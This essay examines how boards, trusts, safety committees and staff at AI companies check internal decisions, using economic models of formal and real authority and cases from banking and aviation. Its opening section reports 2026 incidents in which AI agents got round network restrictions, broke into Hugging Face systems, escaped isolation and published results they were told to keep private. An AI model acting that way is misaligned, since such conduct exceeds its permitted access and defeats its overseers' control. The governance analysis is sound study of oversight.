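# How boards, trusts, committees and safety staff limit decisions inside AI companies, compared with legislative oversight

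## The decisions at stake and the bodies that review them

The companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most of the important choices about them internally. A small number of executives and researchers decide what to train, which tools a model may use, whether employees may work with it before the public can, and when to release it. Each company has bodies meant to limit those choices, which may include a board of directors, a trust, safety committees, safety teams, auditors and outside assessors. A legislature can try to limit the same choices from outside. For each of these bodies, the question is whether it can stop a company's leaders or researchers from doing something, and whether it would know about it in time.

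Events at OpenAI in 2026 show why the timing matters. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human direction) got round network restrictions in the company's training and testing systems and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), citing a United Nations panel's brief, reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Presumably somebody at OpenAI had the power to halt the work in May, but they did not know there was something to halt.

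Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, meaning whether anyone can monitor or stop a system, from institutional control, meaning whether identifiable people are in a position to decide that it should stop. OpenAI has since improved its technical control. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company now has a "control room" that can cut off further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. That shortens the delay between an order and its effect. The delay between May and July was of a different kind, and a faster switch would not have shortened it.

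### The decisions

Discretion is the room a person has to choose among courses of action that no rule or superior has settled in advance. In an AI company it matters most in these decisions:

- starting or continuing a training run
- giving a model tools or access to a network
- internal deployment, which is use of a model by the company's own staff or systems before or without public release
- public release
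- waiving a safeguard
- disclosing an incident
- assigning staff and computing power

OpenAI made several such decisions in the summer of 2026. It paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also stopped running its frontier models on research workloads that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. After another model got past its network isolation on 20 September, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. Pauses like these attract headlines and the workload assessments that follow do not,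 but each assessment is also a decision about what a powerful model may access.

Internal deployment is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to IT之家, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure during internal deployment, and OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, both involving models that the public never had access to: the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which a model posted its test results publicly after being told to keep them private.

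There is less formal review at this stage than at release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", with respect to the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own policy on dangerous capabilities, applies earlier, requiring safeguards during development once a model crosses the highest threshold, "Critical". That version may be replaced. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

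Waiving a safeguard can be sensible. Evaluators often work with "helpful-only" variants of a model, which lack the public version's guardrails, to find out what the model can do without them. Transformer notes that the models that broke into Hugging Face were of this kind. When guardrails are removed, someone still has to judge whether the test environment will contain what they would have prevented.

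Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI first uses its own incident plan to decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. It then analyses whether the law requires it to report the event. If staff classify an event as minor, a regulator may never learn that there was any question about it.

Budgets for computing power and staff determine how much checking anyone can do. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it covers, according to Help Net Security. A safety team can request that computing power, but only someone who controls the budget can grant it, and researchers are asking that person for the same machines for training.

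Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A body that reviews only the release has to take the earlier decisions as given. Companies can also remove some discretion by setting rules in advance. At OpenAI, teams that receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff on duty still have to judge what counts as a false alert.

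### Directors, duties and the public benefit corporation

Most of the internal bodies get whatever power they have from company law, which for OpenAI and Anthropic mainly means the law of Delaware, the American state where both are incorporated. A board of directors holds ultimate legal authority over a company. The Delaware Code, in *Directors and Officers*, puts the business of every corporation under the management or direction of its board. In a large company, the board directs the business by hiring and dismissing the chief executive and approving major plans, and it leaves daily decisions to executives and the staff who report to them. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove directors, with or without a reason.

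Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of a person who manages something on behalf of others. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's explanation for non-specialists, describes two. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to use their position for personal advantage and requires them to make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior management follows them. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors without a conflict of interest acted properly, and do not second-guess decisions they made carefully and in good faith, even if those decisions turned out badly. Directors usually breach the duty of care only if they were grossly negligent.

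The law thus governs how a board decides more than what it decides. A board that approved a dangerous training run after reading a competent memorandum about it would probably face little risk from a stockholder lawsuit. It would not have to verify the memorandum either. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Under the state's guide, directors should read such reports critically, but a part-time director has few other sources of information.

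OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code, in *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. On paper, this is a considerable change from the duties of an ordinary company's directors. For example, a director who delays a profitable model because it might injure outsiders is doing what the statute describes.

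It is harder to make a reluctant director do so. The statute creates no duty to people who would gain from the public benefit or be harmed by the company's conduct. It treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders. To sue to enforce the balancing, stockholders must hold at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. For a company worth $100 billion, listing would therefore lower the threshold from $2 billion to $2 million. This could soon matter in practice, since Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic is preparing to list.

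The courts have barely begun to interpret these provisions. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) that a July 2026 ruling was the first by that court, Delaware's main business court, to address PBCs. The dispute, which did not involve AI, concerned a financing deal that shifted control of a PBC named MPower. The plaintiffs complained that a special committee of its board should have searched harder for a better offer. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price for stockholders. The court held in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026) that a duty to pursue price alone would contradict the balancing requirement. It then applied the statutory protection for directors. The plaintiffs had conceded that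 the committee was disinterested, and their complaint addressed only the price, not the other interests that the directors had to inform themselves about. They said that the record showed no balancing, but they had never used their right to ask for the company's books.

The ruling suggests that the public benefit corporation form expands directors' discretion more than it limits it. The form legally protects directors who act cautiously but gives outsiders very few ways to put pressure on those who don't.

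Companies use the word "committee" for two different things. Under Delaware company law, a board committee consists only of directors and can exercise whatever board powers the resolution creating it grants, with a few exceptions such as changing the bylaws. A committee of managers consists of employees and has only the authority that executives delegate to it. Executives can overrule its advice or change its membership, unless the board has decided otherwise.

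### The bodies

The board is the only internal body with general legal authority over the company. A trust such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is separate from the board and acts mainly by choosing directors. The LTBT elects a majority of Anthropic's board. A board safety committee is a group of directors who specialise in safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, can halt a release, and it belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company.

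Lower in the company, a staff advisory group reviews the evidence about a model and makes recommendations to management, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. A safety team tests models, builds safeguards and watches for misbehaviour. An internal audit unit, independent of management, reports to the board on whether the company's controls work as described. Companies also bring in outside assessors, some of them "embedded", with access to internal systems and staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

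Few companies have all of these bodies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers and found a board-level risk committee at only three. Only Anthropic, through its trust, had a clear oversight body beyond the board, and ten of the twelve scored zero on that item. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. These scores measure what companies had written down by the end of 2025, and a company may do more or less than its policy states.

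### Authority, information and independence

Three questions make such different bodies comparable.

A body's authority depends on what it can order or forbid, and at what stage. A recommendation leaves the decision with whoever already held it, while a veto lets the body block it. A committee that can delay a launch may still have no say over a training run that began months earlier, or over the engineers who have been using the model since. Rosenbacke and colleagues list time as a separate condition of control, alongside information, authority and independence. Here, time counts as part of information and authority, because facts and orders are both of little use when they come too late.

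ADReview bodies differ in how much they can learn without the cooperation of the people they check. A committee that relies on executives' briefings learns only what the executives think worth telling it. Reformers have found this dependence hard to eliminate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, proposes an independent board to make the final decision on each internal use of a model, but the board would base its decision on a report from a team of the company's own staff.

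*Independence: who appoints, pays and removes its members?* The same study concedes that an external board is only as good as its protection against people who can overrule or disband it. Directors can also be legally independent without being independent in the everyday sense. Under Delaware's PBC law, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, so a director with a large financial stake in a release may still count as disinterested. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out in its *November update* that OpenAI's nonprofit board has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but shares the right to fire them.

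A body can improve on one of these counts but not another. When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May, the committee included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the board. By September, Altman was no longer a member and the committee could delay launches, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The committee had gained authority and independence but not a better source of information, because under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* the company's leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases.

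The same three questions apply to legislatures: what they can forbid a developer to do and how early, what they can find out when the company doesn't want to disclose it, and who chooses, funds and can remove their members.

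## How discretion escapes formal checks in organisations

A committee with the power to stop a release can use that power well only if it understands what is being released. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give examples of the gap. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. At each level, the people with the right to decide depend on better-informed people below them.

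### A model of formal and real authority

The model has a superior and a subordinate, such as a board and its management, or a thesis adviser and a student. They can carry out one of several projects or none, and at the start the projects all look alike to both. At least one project is bad enough that neither would want to pick at random. Both then investigate. The superior learns what every project would bring with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. Each otherwise learns nothing.

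A superior who knows enough about the possible projects picks the one she likes best. If only her subordinate knows enough, she approves his proposal, because she expects to gain from it and would gain nothing by refusing. He then has real authority, although she still has the right to decide. If neither of them knows enough, no project goes ahead.

Let B be the superior's gain from her own favourite project and b the subordinate's gain from his. Their interests overlap, so each also gains something from the other's favourite. The superior expects αB when his favourite goes ahead, and the subordinate expects βb when hers does. Both α and β are greater than 0 and no greater than 1. When α is 1, his favourite serves her as well as her own would, and when α is close to 0 it is worth almost nothing to her. With g(E) and h(e) for the cost of each person's effort, the payoffs are:

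Superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − h(e)

In both lines, the term beginning with E covers cases where the superior is informed, and the term beginning with (1 − E) covers cases where only the subordinate is.

The subordinate's information gets him his own way only when the superior has none. If she is informed with probability E and getting his way is worth b to him, the marginal value of his effort is (1 − E)b. Suppose b is 1 and effort e reduces his payoff by e²/2. The marginal reduction is then e, so he stops at e = 1 − E and puts in less effort the more often she is informed.

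| Superior informed (E) | Subordinate informed (e) | Superior decides | Subordinate's proposal prevails | No informed proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 1% | 9% |

The superior has the right to decide every case, but when E, the probability that she understands the options, is 0.1, she controls only a tenth of them. Raising E to 0.5 gives her control of half. It also leads the subordinate to expect to be overruled more often and to investigate less, so nobody understands the options in a quarter of cases. In this example that share equals E(1 − E), which peaks at E = 0.5. A half-informed board can therefore leave more cases unexamined than a board that knows almost nothing. The numbers depend on how hard investigating is assumed to be, but in the model the subordinate always investigates less as the superior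 learns more.

Whether closer supervision helps the superior depends on α. If B is 1 and we ignore the effort that checking takes, her expected benefit is 0.1 + 0.81α at E = 0.1 and 0.5 + 0.25α at E = 0.5. The two are equal when α is about 0.71. If α is higher, extra checking makes her worse off, because she loses more from his reduced effort than she gains from getting her own way. If α is lower, she benefits from extra checking. At α = 0.3, for example, raising E from 0.1 to 0.5 increases her expected benefit from 0.34 to 0.58.

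This argument against close supervision has a limit. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with situations in which both people know beforehand what would be wrong, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and more checking simply improves behaviour. The distinction matters for safety work because an AI company makes decisions of both types. A board that second-guesses which experiments researchers run may discourage them from thinking hard about the choice, but checking whether they ran a test that company policy required would probably not stifle any initiative.

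The model also leaves harm to outsiders out of both people's payoffs, so a perfectly informed board would choose whatever it liked best. The directors of a public benefit corporation are supposed to weigh outsiders' interests, but if they give those interests little weight, better information will only help them get what they already wanted.

Several ordinary conditions keep E low. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. Aghion and Tirole show that, in their model, it is always best for an organisation to be somewhat overloaded, because subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their superior is obviously too busy to interfere. Sharing the checking among several people does not necessarily increase it. When equal partners split the return on a project, each receives only a fraction of the benefit of investigating it and may leave the work to the others.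 Adding partners reduces total checking if the cost of effort has the same quadratic form as in the example, but increases it if each partner can easily do a little checking and no more.

### What a committee does when it does not know

The uninformed superior approves because she expects even a self-serving proposal to do her some good. That assumption may not suit a decision to release a dangerous product. Aghion and Tirole consider the exception in a footnote, where one of the options would bring her a loss and the subordinate can give her evidence that she is able to verify. She can then refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that option out. Her right to refuse lets her obtain the most important piece of information, but she still doesn't know which of the remaining options she would prefer, so she accepts his choice among them.

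Similarly, a safety committee's influence depends heavily on what happens when it is undecided. Suppose the committee understands the evidence in 10% of cases. If a model is released unless the committee objects, it can make an informed objection in at most those 10%, and staff who want the release lose nothing by not explaining the evidence in the rest. If a model is held back until the committee is satisfied, the committee's ignorance delays the release, so the same staff have a reason to inform it.

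The stricter default delays harmless products as well as dangerous ones. In the model, doing nothing is worth exactly zero, but a company that holds back a finished product gives up revenue, so its executives will press for exceptions. The default also depends on evidence that the committee can check for itself. Aghion and Tirole call such information "hard" and a recommendation that the listener cannot verify "soft". A committee that receives only soft information has to refuse everything or take the staff's word, and few companies would keep a committee that refused everything.

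### Why executives may tell a strict board less

A default of "do not release" gives staff a reason to produce evidence for what they want, but much less reason to volunteer bad news, especially about decisions that need no approval.

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) analyse this problem between a chief executive and the board that advises and monitors him. If he tells the directors more, they can advise him better but also supervise him more closely. He may therefore be reluctant to share information with an independent board, which is a tougher monitor. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best choice.

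Aghion and Tirole reach a related result by supposing that the subordinate already knows something that would make the superior's own investigation easier. Sharing it makes her more likely to be informed, in which case he gets βb, but lowers his chance of getting his own way, which is worth eb. He therefore shares it only if β is greater than e. In the example with E at 0.1, he would share it only if her favourite project gave him more than 90% of what his own would.

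Appointing more independent directors, the usual remedy for a weak board, may therefore leave the board with less information. If directors who are friendlier to management do learn more, they could in principle prevent mistakes that a stricter board would never hear about. However, they would have to be willing to act on what they know.

A chief executive might tell sympathetic directors about a bad test result because he expects them to let the launch go ahead. In this theory, he also discloses to get advice, so if he doesn't want any, he has little incentive to tell any board anything.

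Evidence on real boards is inconclusive. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach point out that a board's make-up and its actions influence each other. If companies with independent directors had more scandals, independence might have cut the directors off from information, or investors might have demanded independent directors because the companies were already in trouble. Adams and colleagues suggest reading many studies of boards as joint evidence about how companies select directors and what those directors do.

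### Keeping a decision away from the reviewer

Directors can compare a proposal only with alternatives that somebody has prepared. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What do Boards Really Do?*, examined the minutes of board meetings and found that directors saw a single option in 99% of the issues they discussed and disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. Whoever selects that option makes much of the decision before the board meets. If a head teacher shows the school's governors only one quotation for a new roof, they can either accept it or keep the old roof.

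The same minutes also contain evidence that the boards were active. In 63% of meetings, directors at least once asked for further information, took an initiative of their own or did not vote with the chief executive. The low rate of disagreement is also hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole warn that a count of overruled proposals misses those that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. A superior may also deliberately let small matters pass so that her staff keep taking the initiative on large ones. The sample is also unusual because the Israeli government had a controlling stake in all the companies, according to *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

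Timing, like selection, can weaken a formal check. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors, or the outside members of a thesis jury, usually have to approve a document if they get involved only after it arrives. In their analysis of urgent decisions, investigation delays a product that will soon be obsolete. The shorter the product's life, the less thoroughly the superior investigates, and if she trusts the subordinate enough she does not investigate at all. Aghion and Tirole add, without working it out formally, that a late proposal could be a warning sign, since a subordinate whose project suits only himself has the most to gain from leaving little time for review.

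Other decisions escape review because of how someone classifies them. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare clerks and other public employees who deal directly with citizens, describes prison guards who report inmates for "silent insolence". If a guard decides that a dirty look was harmless, he files no report, and his superiors have nothing to examine. Similarly, a manager who needs a second signature for any order over $10,000 can avoid it by splitting a $12,000 purchase into two orders of $6,000. OpenAI's staff make this kind of choice when they decide whether an event counts as a safety incident.

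A subordinate can also act first and let the reviewer find out later. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement where the subordinate needs no prior approval, but his superior can stop the project afterwards at a cost. Suppose stopping it costs her 5, the project is worth nothing to her, and her preferred alternative is worth either 3 or 10. If he asked beforehand, she would choose the alternative in both cases. Once the project is running, she stops it only if the alternative is worth 10. They compare this to impeachment, which lets a legislature take authority back from a president, but only at considerable cost.

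A superior may choose this arrangement because it encourages initiative while letting her keep some control. But the subordinate can escape review by starting without permission, or by rushing to raise the cost of stopping. If he can raise it to 11 before she looks, she will never stop him. People who build a house extension without planning permission similarly bet that officials who would have rejected the drawings will hesitate to order a demolition.

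### Exceptions, new rules and new reviewers

A rule can stay in force while the people who apply it make exceptions to it. Lipsky gives the example of programmes in Boston that offered some defendants counselling, training or job placement before trial. The programmes had fairly strict entry conditions and used an initial interview to select people who would benefit. Judges sent them more defendants than they could handle, sometimes ignoring both the interview and the conditions. The administrators had a formal right to refuse, but found it difficult to do so because their programmes would not exist without the judges' referrals.

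Somebody who would otherwise need many exceptions to a rule may prefer to change the rule. A courier that keeps missing its noon deadline, for example, can promise delivery "during the day" instead, which removes the basis for most complaints. The closest support for this in the classic literature is *Institutionalized Organizations*, in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations, together with the society around them, often redefine what they produce in vaguer terms, and that this weakens outsiders' rights of inspection and control. Their example is American schools, which once provided rather specific training judged by strict criteria of efficiency, and came to provide a loosely defined service judged by whether it leads to the right certificates. Meyer and Rowan do not claim that school managers did this to evade inspectors, and many other people were involved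 in the change, but the effect on an inspector is similar whether or not evasion was the aim.

Executives who cannot persuade a committee may be able to influence who sits on it. The model of formal and real authority shows why this works. A reviewer who agrees with the staff more often (a higher α) also has less reason to investigate them, because the superior's gain from additional checking is (1 − αe)B. If e is 0.9, replacing a reviewer whose α is 0.3 with one whose α is 0.9 cuts that gain from 0.73B to 0.19B. The committee's written powers stay the same, so an outsider who reads only its charter would notice no change.

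### Judgement at the front line

The people who evade a check in these examples mostly know they are doing so. Lipsky describes discretion that the work itself creates, without anyone having to seize it. He argues that the combined decisions and routines of front-line public employees become their agency's policy, whatever legislators or senior administrators intended.

Writing more rules does not necessarily reduce this discretion, because staff who cannot apply every rule have to choose among them. In Lipsky's account, welfare regulations are so extensive and change so often that clerks can follow only the most basic. Police officers could not make an arrest for every offence they see in a working day, and their superiors expect them to apply the law selectively because it is so detailed. Federal civil-rights officers had so many duties and so few resources that they set their own priorities.

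Front-line employees and their managers also have different priorities. Managers care about results and anything that might expose them to criticism. Employees need to get through the day's cases safely in too little time, so they develop shortcuts their managers have not approved. Managers may tolerate these shortcuts because the agency could not function without them. As Lipsky puts it, "If everything receives priority, nothing does," so managers can threaten serious sanctions to enforce only a few policies.

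These findings carry over to AI companies only in part. Lipsky studied employees who deal with members of the public, many of them poor and unable to go elsewhere, and AI researchers have no such clients. But he attributes discretion to more general conditions. The tasks are too complicated for detailed instructions, and there is more to check than anyone has time for. An engineer working through a queue of security alerts at night is in roughly that position. Lipsky does not regard the problem as hopeless. According to the publisher's description of his book's expanded edition, public managers have found ways over the years to bring front-line work closer to their agencies' goals.

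### Committees detached from daily work

Meyer and Rowan ask why organisations kept adding official rules and charts even though researchers had repeatedly found that daily work departs from them. They argue that an organisation sets up many of its offices and procedures because laws, courts, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of a properly run organisation. Having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. In one of their examples, as safety and pollution became public issues, organisations took on the related programmes and professions.

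Procedures adopted for this reason often fit the work badly, and close inspection would make this public. Organisations therefore keep inspection light and let staff sort out practical matters informally. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. They write that hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement. A company does the same on a small scale if it appoints a fire warden because its insurer requires one, then never holds a drill.

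Decoupled organisations rely on what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence and good faith, in which insiders and outsiders alike assume that everyone is doing their job properly. This does not require cynicism, and committed employees often make things work behind the scenes in ways the official procedures do not allow for. But assuming good faith discourages the questions that a reviewer is there to ask.

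Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces, and they mention research and development units as well as schools. The safety of a new AI model is hard to judge, so a safety committee at an AI company could plausibly become detached from the work it oversees. The paper supports only that possibility, because it argues from examples and does not measure how common such detachment is. A committee that a company created for show may also acquire real work later. An organisation chart would not show whether this had happened, so a record of launches the committee delayed, or of tests staff repeated at its request, would be better evidence.

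### The case for leaving some discretion

A gap between rules and practice is not always a failure, because general rules don't fit every case. Meyer and Rowan mention conventional medical treatments that make little sense for a particular patient, and safety inspectors who cause intolerable delays. Lipsky adds that people want more than impartiality from public services. They want a judge to consider the circumstances of an offence and a teacher to notice what a particular child can do, and no manual can fully specify how to do either.

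Reviewers also make mistakes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior knows exactly how much she would gain from each project, but no real committee knows that much. A committee may misread a technical report and block something harmless, or insist on a familiar precaution that does not address the danger. Staff closer to the work may see the mistake but be unable to correct it. If they come to expect interference, they may also stop looking for problems that the committee would never have found by itself.

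Reformers have tended to alternate between limiting discretion and extending it. Lipsky describes health planners who developed a fixed procedure to help untrained ambulance dispatchers recognise emergencies and work more efficiently. Other planners were meanwhile trying to replace untrained admissions clerks with health professionals, who would be more sensitive to patients' health problems. Both changes were reasonable, because a checklist may be enough to decide whether to send an ambulance, but deciding what a patient needs on arrival takes training.

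According to Aghion and Tirole, a superior has good reason to delegate a decision when it matters little to her, when she can trust the subordinate, when it matters a great deal to him, or when it is so new that she has no relevant experience. She has good reason to keep decisions that affect other parts of the organisation or its future, and companies have traditionally kept long-term investment decisions at headquarters. Both sets of reasons apply to training a more capable AI model. The work is new, and the researchers understand it better than the directors do, which favours leaving it to them. But its effects reach well beyond the research team, and the researchers' careers and reputations may depend on going ahead.

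## What happened to internal checks in banking, aviation and spaceflight

Banks, aircraft makers and space agencies have relied on risk officers, delegated inspectors and launch reviews for decades. Most of what outsiders know about these checks comes from disasters, because a check that works, such as a rightly postponed launch, doesn't lead to an inquiry. Banking provides better evidence, because many banks went through the same financial crisis with different internal checks.

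### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2013, examined whether American banks with stronger risk management fared better in 2007 and 2008. They studied the 72 publicly traded companies among the 100 largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). Those 72 held 78% of the banking system's assets. They used the companies' filings to build an index of each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009.

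The index combines six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole bank: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the five best-paid executives, and how that person's pay, excluding stock and options, compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average. Ellul and Yerramilli used a statistical procedure to set the weights, so they did not have to decide which facts mattered most.

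The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk during it. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the typical distance of a bank from the average, was associated with tail risk about 10.6% lower. If one bank's shares lost 10% on its worst days, a similar bank with an index that much higher would have lost about 9%. Banks with a higher index also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns. From 1995 to 2010, the same increase was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method.

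Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of the crisis effects, because the estimates come from two exceptional years and the comparison cannot account for every hidden difference between banks. How the stronger banks protected themselves is also unclear. They seemed at first to have held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for a more flexible relationship between a bank's size and its holdings.

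It is harder to show that giving a risk officer a high rank causes a bank to take fewer risks. A cautious bank may do both, in which case the rank might have no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

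The researchers tested in several ways whether stronger risk management lowers a bank's risk or whether cautious banks choose both strong risk management and low risk. Comparing each bank with itself at different times removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer together. The researchers therefore also predicted each bank's risk management index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998. A higher predicted index was still linked to lower tail risk. This method assumes that the other banks' changes affected a bank's later risk only through its own risk management, but banks of similar size may have faced the same competitors and supervisors. The researchers claim only that changing attitudes to risk cannot entirely explain their results.

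### How JPMorgan changed the measure

JPMorgan Chase had the fifth-highest score of the 72 banks before the crisis. In 2012, it lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades from London.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the losses and published its findings in March 2013. The office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, as Mother Jones reported in *I Can't Keep This Going*. One limit applied to value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The office exceeded this limit in January. At the end of that month, the bank introduced a new model that halved the office's estimated value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million, without the traders having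 to sell anything.

The bank changed the model it used to measure risk, so it did not have to raise the limit or grant more exceptions to it. There was a reason to replace the old model, which may have overstated some risks, but the bank's own review later found that the new one relied on spreadsheets and contained an error. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to divide by their average, which made prices look less volatile than they were.

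Many people could have intervened. Approval for the changes to the risk measures went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, according to Mother Jones. The bank sent reports of its breaches to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose officials told the Senate hearing that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The subcommittee found that managers had pressed traders to understate losses, by some $660 million over several months. JPMorgan admitted significant mistakes but said its senior management had acted in good faith and never meant to mislead anyone, International Business Times reported in *Senate Investigation Says JPMorgan Chase Ignored Growing Trading Risks and Hid Losses*.

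JPMorgan's bad year does not refute an average across 72 banks, but it shows a weakness in the index, which records only who held which post and how often a committee met. Nobody at JPMorgan made the traders reduce their positions when they crossed a limit, and a bank's annual report would not reveal that.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

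The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, delegates much of the checking to manufacturers because it does not have enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner itself. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives decided on the agency's behalf whether their colleagues' designs met its requirements. Under an older system, engineers in this role had reported to the FAA. By the time of the MAX, they reported to managers inside Boeing, and the programme's lead administrator was a Boeing vice president.

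Boeing surveyed these representatives in November 2016, a few months before the MAX received its certificate. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence of a problem with the arrangement while its representatives were still working on the aircraft, although the survey measured perceptions and not how often pressure changed a decision.

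*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on its 18-month investigation, gives the fullest account of what happened. In 2016, one authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about its response to faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Colleagues dismissed some of his concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them to the FAA.

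In another case, how Boeing labelled a system, MCAS, affected how closely anyone examined it. A June 2013 email recorded a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and more pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn more attention from the FAA.

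Boeing also had a warning from a simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the test, and no rule required it to.

More independent inspectors might not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In a draft survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns or incidents, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them.

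Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so its harsher judgements of motive deserve some caution. Its account of the emails and test results draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Members of both parties also supported a bill to reform certification that the committee took up the same month, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020).

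### The directors' duty of oversight

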